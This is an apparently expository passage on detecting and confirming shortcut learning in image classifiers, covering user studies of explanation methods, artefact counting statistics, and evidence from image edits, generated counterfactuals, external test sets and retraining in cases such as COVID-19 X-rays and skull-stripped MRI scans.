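Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible artefacts and told the other nothing. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Biased model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Biased model, warning |
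|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the three explanations led people to reject the biased model, although each lowered its median rating from 4 to a neutral 3. With a warning, only TCAV lowered the median below 3. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) had similarly found that participants did not convincingly reject a biased model, even though the explanation maps reflected the planted backgrounds (sky behind every bird and bamboo behind every dog).

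People may identify a model's biases as well from its predictions alone as they do with added explanations. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested this with pictures of two abstract animals that differed in leg position. They planted biases in the animals' colour and the shape of their body blocks, then asked participants which features affected the model's predictions. Of the 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers.

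| Explanation shown | Correct answers, all features | Correct answers, colour |
|---|---|---|
| Images sorted by the model's score | 81% | 59% |
| Images altered to change the score | 85% | 82% |
| Automatically found concepts, shown as highlighted regions | 32% | 32% |

Guessing would give 50%. The overall difference between sorted and altered images was not significant, though altered images helped people find the colour bias. The study did not test attribution maps, but they have the same problem as the highlighted regions, since an animal's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Many participants expected a relevant feature to hold in every image, and most of them missed the colour bias. Dataset-level statistics could help because they show tendencies even when some images are exceptions.

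*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis, describes an experiment in which participants were worse at predicting a model's decisions when shown maps unrelated to the model than when shown no maps. For *DEXTER* (2025), 100 crowd workers rated written reports on models with and without a planted gender bias. They judged finished reports, so the study did not test whether people can discover a bias themselves.

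### Single maps and aggregated maps

Most of these tests concern single maps. Adebayo and colleagues averaged their similarity scores over many images, but each score compared individual maps, so their results for unknown artefacts do not show that aggregation would fail. An auditor who combined the maps of a whole class would automatically include the tagged images.

Aggregation could also strengthen weak signals. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier was right about 72% of the time when given one map of a flat shape from a model trained with noise. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 maps from the same model would be right about 99% of the time. The real gain would probably be smaller, because its errors on maps from the same model tend to be correlated.

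False alarms can remain after aggregation. Clark and colleagues combined the maps of all watermarked test images to find the pattern that explained most of the variation. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for every method, even with models trained without watermarked images.

Aggregation methods have had some success with artefacts the researchers already knew about. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a model with built-in explanations for whole classes. When the researchers added a text tag to chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, the tag was readable in that class's explanation. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) had already judged Attri-Net and SHAP the best of the methods they compared, and reliable enough to identify faulty model behaviour.

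Tests on transformers, including OSCAR's, have also used known artefacts. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), a vision transformer learned to associate a white circle with sunglasses. A separate network, trained to explain the original transformer, at first missed the circle, but its map moved to the circle after up to five rounds of adjustment to the biased transformer.

Two recent methods come closer to searching for unknown artefacts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for sounds that recur across many explanations. The researchers planted five correlations, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The method identified three of these clearly but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms, but five cases are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

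*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) examines models that use both images and text. Its method flags predictions that rely more heavily than usual on one of the two. It flagged every tested case with a planted image marker and 74% of those with a planted text marker, with no false alarms. Users don't have to specify the marker, but the method needs reference inputs that show the model's usual behaviour, so it could miss a shortcut that is already part of that behaviour.

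None of the experiments described so far tested Global Saliency, Segment Attribution Tables, OSCAR, GEBI or SpRAy on a planted image bias that the person running the method didn't know about. Hinns and Martens had added "watermark" to their list of segments, and Delzer and Bender knew the unwanted features when they chose SpRAy's settings. SpRAy did reveal the unexpected aeroplane shortcut, but we cannot tell from one discovery in a real model how many other shortcuts SpRAy missed. To measure that, researchers would have to give auditors a mixture of models, some trained with an artefact linked to the label and others with the same artefact balanced across classes, without telling them which is which or what to look for.

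## Confirming a suspected bias by inspection and intervention

A suspicious cluster or a high-ranking segment gives the auditor a hypothesis, such as "this model uses black frames to recognise malignant lesions, because frames are more common in malignant pictures". The auditor can count frames to check whether they are more common in malignant pictures, but needs an intervention to check whether the model uses them.

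### Counting artefacts without the maps

Anyone who searches 60 pictures for something they have in common will probably find something. A sound count guards against this in five steps.

1. Write down the artefacts to look for, with a definition of each and a category for anything else.
2. Draw a control sample from the same class but outside the cluster, and mix it with the cluster's pictures.
3. Have at least two reviewers label every picture separately, without seeing the maps or knowing which pictures came from the cluster.
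4. Measure how well the reviewers agree, then settle the disagreements.
5. Have them label pictures from the other classes in the same way, and compare how common the artefact is in each class.

Suppose 145 of 1,000 malignant pictures have black frames, and a cluster of 60 pictures contains 45 of them. The cluster's precision is the share of its pictures that have frames, and its recall is the share of all framed pictures that it contains:

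Precision = 45 / 60 = 75%

Recall = 45 / 145 ≈ 31%

Outside the cluster, only 100 of 940 pictures (11%) have frames, so frames are concentrated in the cluster. But the cluster misses more than two-thirds of the framed pictures. The model may still use the frames in those 100 pictures, as their maps may differ for another reason, such as the width of the frame.

A real auditor would have to estimate the recall from the control sample. If 6 of 60 control pictures have frames, the auditor would estimate that there are 94 framed pictures outside the cluster and that the recall is 32%. With such a small sample, the true share of pictures outside the cluster that have frames could plausibly be from 5% to 20%, which puts the recall between 19% and 49%.

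These figures all describe malignant pictures, so they can't show whether frames are a dataset bias. If 145 of 1,000 benign pictures also have frames, a frame gives no information about the diagnosis. If only 29 do, frames are five times as common in malignant pictures and are a dataset bias.

Simple percentage agreement between reviewers can be misleading when an artefact is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

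κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers label 120 pictures and disagree on 12, so they agree on 90%. If each marked 51 pictures as framed, chance agreement is 0.425² + 0.575² ≈ 51%, and κ is about 80%. If each marked only six, the 12 disagreements mean they never marked the same picture. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, and κ is about −5%.

Even careful reviewers miss cues that are hard to see. A reviewer looking at one X-ray at a time, for example, could easily overlook a slight difference in sharpness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search of four collections of COVID-19 chest X-rays with networks that each detect one kind of cue. In COVIDx, an early open collection, sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative X-rays. The other three collections, which medical professionals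 had curated, showed no such difference.

### Two human checks of ImageNet

Reviewers can count frames without maps, but they usually need maps to judge which feature a model responds to, and a map can influence their answer. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) shows a picture in which the highlighted area covers both a cougar and some wires. A reviewer might well name the cougar, but when the researchers altered the picture to strengthen the feature, the result suggested that the model was responding to the wires.

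Researchers used maps and altered pictures together in a large check of ImageNet. They started from a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because the units of such networks often respond to things people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they chose the five units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score on average. Five crowd workers per unit then decided whether its feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. In 93 classes, a majority of workers placed at least one feature outside the main object. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", a majority placed all five features outside it.

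The workers had seen only five pictures per feature, so Singla and Feizi checked whether the labels held for more pictures. For each of the 160 spurious features, they took the 65 pictures that activated it most and asked workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 features (95%), most workers thought the maps marked the same thing in both sets.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, checked all 1,000 classes. They looked at combinations of units that capture the main differences between pictures of the same class, rather than at single units. For "hummingbird", one combination picked out pictures with a bird feeder, which was visible in 15% of the training pictures. The top five single units had missed it because they responded to similar groups of pictures. One researcher spent about 45 seconds on each class, or 13 hours in all, and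 flagged 337 features. A second person checked these and rejected 15.

| | Singla and Feizi | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes checked | 232 | 1,000 |
| Features per class | 5 | 10 |
| Raters | Five crowd workers per feature | One researcher, then a second for the flagged features |
| Features judged spurious | 160 of 1,160 (14%) | 322 of 10,000 (3%) |
| Classes with such a feature | 93 | 233 |

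The percentages differ partly because Neuhaus and colleagues used a stricter definition. They looked for features strong enough to trigger the class without the object, while Singla and Feizi counted any feature outside the object. Neither figure is a good estimate of how common shortcuts are. Singla and Feizi chose many of their classes because networks did especially well or badly on them. In the study by Neuhaus and colleagues, the second person saw only the features that the first had flagged, so the low rejection rate doesn't account for features that the first person missed. The raters in both studies saw maps, and Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss cues without a location, such as gender.

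### Adding or removing the artefact

Interventions differ in how much of a hypothesis they can confirm. Editing a picture tests whether the model reacts to the artefact, and using a realistic generated picture reduces the risk that the model is reacting to the edit itself. Testing on pictures from another source can show whether performance drops outside the original dataset. Showing that the correlation in the training data caused the model to rely on the artefact requires retraining the model on data without that correlation.

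DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used image edits to test networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They collected their data the same way several published systems had. Nearly all the negative images came from one American hospital, and all the positive ones from an online collection gathered largely from scientific publications. A network could therefore do well just by recognising an image's source.

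The attribution maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked the letters that label the patient's left or right side, the edges of the picture or the shoulders. In an Allen School (2021) article about the study, Janizek warned that a system might appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images."

The researchers then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the positive X-rays. The network's output is in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the probability of COVID-19.

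| X-ray and edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, with the positive picture's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Positive, with the negative picture's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative, with the shoulders moved | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control, they made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size. In the positive picture, no random patch lowered the score as much as the marker did. In the negative picture, four random patches raised the score more than the marker did, which gives a p-value of (4 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.005.

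This is strong evidence that the network's output for these pictures depended on the marker. However, at a 50% threshold, none of the three edits would have changed the predicted class. The p-values also come from comparing different edits of the same picture, so they do not measure how often markers affect the output across the dataset. To measure that, an auditor has to edit hundreds of pictures, as in the experiment that pasted frames onto skin lesions.

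Adding an artefact tests whether it is enough to change a prediction, and removing it tests whether the model needs it. The two tests can give different results. In the earlier example, either the horse or the watermark is enough for the model to predict "horse", so removing the watermark from a picture of a horse has no effect, but adding it to a picture of a car changes the prediction. Removal also requires something to replace the missing pixels, and covering suspected regions gave mixed results in the OSCAR experiments.

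Singla and Feizi added noise instead of black patches, so the picture's content stayed visible. A standard network recognised 95.4% of pictures of drakes. Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any feature of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all classes, however, noise on spurious regions and noise on the objects lowered the accuracy of four networks by similar amounts.

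Neuhaus and colleagues searched for real photographs that showed the spurious feature without the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird, so they did not need to edit any images. They collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features and used AUROC to measure how well a network's class probability separated them from pictures of the class. A large convolutional network trained on standard ImageNet scored 80%, and one pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 91%. More data therefore seems to reduce the problem without removing it.

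Unedited photographs are good evidence that a feature can trigger the class, but the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four networks had already assigned to the wrong class. The scores are therefore useful for comparing networks, but they don't measure how often a network would mistake an ordinary bird feeder for a hummingbird.

### Generating realistic versions of a picture

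Image generators can make changes that would be difficult by hand. DeGrave and colleagues trained one to make COVID-19-negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. It changed the lungs in ways that fit the disease, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. The networks trained to detect COVID-19 usually assigned the altered X-rays to the opposite class.

That result confirms that the altered features together affect the prediction, but it does not show which of them changed it. The generator had also learned how the two collections differ, and a classifier does not necessarily use all of those differences.

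*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) makes more specific changes. It takes a real chest X-ray and a short text, such as "right upper lobe mass", and adds that finding. It is meant to leave the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged. A radiologist and a radiologist in training each judged 400 altered pictures without knowing the text, and found 93% of the 800 realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the pictures meant to show them. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared in only 76% and 70%.

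They then altered X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal and gave them to four existing diagnostic models. In all four, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others. Ark+ showed the weakest effect overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for all findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. The models may have learned that one abnormality makes others more likely. An attribution map could easily hide this shortcut by marking the real abnormality.

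Some of these changes may have been correct, because the generator also added unrequested findings. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the pictures generated for most other findings, and in 92% of those for fluid in the lungs. A model that raised its prediction for an enlarged heart was therefore often right. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the generator may make changes too subtle for people to see. The readers' realism score may be too high, because the study did not mix in real X-rays as a control.

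Other generators search for a change that reverses the audited model's own prediction, and they can reveal a shortcut that has no location in the image, such as an object's size. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* shows that, for the follicle model described earlier, the generator at first changed the follicle's size. After the researchers corrected the model, the generator changed the layers of cells that define the class.

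A weak generator can miss the shortcut. On the synthetic squares, where the model relied on the brightness of the background, correction with the best generator raised mean accuracy across groups from 51.1% to 94.5%, while correction with ACE, an older generator, left it at 51.1%. The paper attributes such failures partly to a bias towards features that cover few pixels. An auditor using such a generator might see no change in the background and wrongly conclude that the model ignored it.

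### Testing on pictures from another source

Data from a new source can break many correlations at once, including ones nobody has noticed. DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset from two Spanish collections and tested each network on both datasets.

| Training data | AUROC, same source | AUROC, other source |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and online collection | 99.2% | 76% |
| Two Spanish collections | 99.5% | 70% |

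Guessing scores 50%, so the networks lost about 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. The second result surprised the researchers, who had expected fewer shortcuts in collections from a single region. However, the positive pictures came from several hospitals and the negative ones from only one, and the two collections covered different periods.

Performance can fall for reasons other than shortcuts. Patients in the new source may be less ill, or doctors may have defined the disease differently. DeGrave and colleagues tested one such explanation by counting Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The performance of networks trained with these labels still fell from 97.3% to 74%. Using simpler networks did not eliminate the drop either.

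Good performance on a new source does not rule out shortcuts, because both sources may share them. The researchers found that, in both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The patient's position also differed between positive and negative pictures in similar ways in the two datasets. Even the 76% may therefore depend partly on shortcuts. Testing on a new source cannot identify which feature is responsible, so it works best alongside edits to particular features.

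### Retraining without the correlation

Retraining tests the cause most directly. In the invented case, 145 of 1,000 malignant pictures and 29 of 1,000 benign ones have frames. Leaving out 119 of the framed malignant pictures brings both shares to about 3%. For comparison, the auditor should train other networks on the same amount of data, leaving out 119 malignant pictures at random, and use several random seeds for each version. If inserted frames stop affecting the outputs of only the networks trained on the balanced data, the correlation between frames and malignancy is a likely cause. However, the balanced set also contains fewer frames in total, so those networks may have had less chance to learn to detect them. The pasted-frame experiment suggested earlier for skin lesions avoids this problem because both training sets contain the same number of frames.

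Researchers can also retrain a network after removing one kind of information from every picture. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) did this with 990 brain scans from Alzheimer's patients and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex. They studied skull-stripping, a common step in which software deletes everything around the brain and leaves a sharp edge against a black background.

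They trained the same type of network on whole-head scans and on skull-stripped ones. They also made black-and-white versions with three brightness thresholds, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter but kept some of the brain's shape. The table shows AUROC on new scans from the same source and on Austrian scans from the researchers' own studies.

| Version of the scan | Whole head, same source | Whole head, Austrian | Skull-stripped, same source | Skull-stripped, Austrian |
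|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grey levels | 71% | 72% | 82% | 73% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 63% | 53% | 78% | 58% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 73% | 53% | 80% | 53% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78% | 69% | 82% | 68% |

On skull-stripped scans from the same source, removing the grey levels lowered the networks' performance by at most four points, so shape and volume were nearly enough on their own. This does not prove that networks trained on grey levels ignored them, because a retrained network can learn to use different evidence.

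The average relevance maps offer some support, since the high scores were mostly at the edge of the brain. But the researchers used the positive-only rule of relevance propagation, which can highlight sharp edges regardless of the class. They also clustered the scans and the maps with SpRAy. Of the three versions they compared most closely, only the whole-head scans with the high threshold had map clusters that matched patients and healthy people. In that version, one group of maps highlighted parts of the skull. The clusters raised a new suspicion but added little to the case against skull-stripping, and the evidence for that case comes mainly from the altered scans.

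The brain's outline may not be a shortcut at all, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain. The Austrian scans provide stronger evidence. With the original grey levels, skull-stripping gave an advantage of 11 points on the original source but only one point on the Austrian scans. Brain volumes after skull-stripping also differed systematically between the two sources, so much of the advantage may have been specific to the original data. However, the Austrian patients came from one study and the healthy people from another, and differences between those studies could have raised or lowered the scores.

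Retraining can create new shortcuts. Cooke and colleagues trained a diagnostic model on real and altered X-rays to weaken the links between findings. AUROC rose by 3% to 19% on two datasets, and by 1% to 11% for five of six findings in external tests. But each altered X-ray had only one added finding, and the new model tended to underestimate a finding when another was present.

When every positive picture comes from one source and every negative picture from another, as in the COVID-19 datasets, rebalancing the data by removing pictures cannot break the link between label and source. Janizek points out that the usual correction techniques also fail in this situation. The remedy is to collect positive and negative pictures from the same hospitals, with the same equipment and processing.
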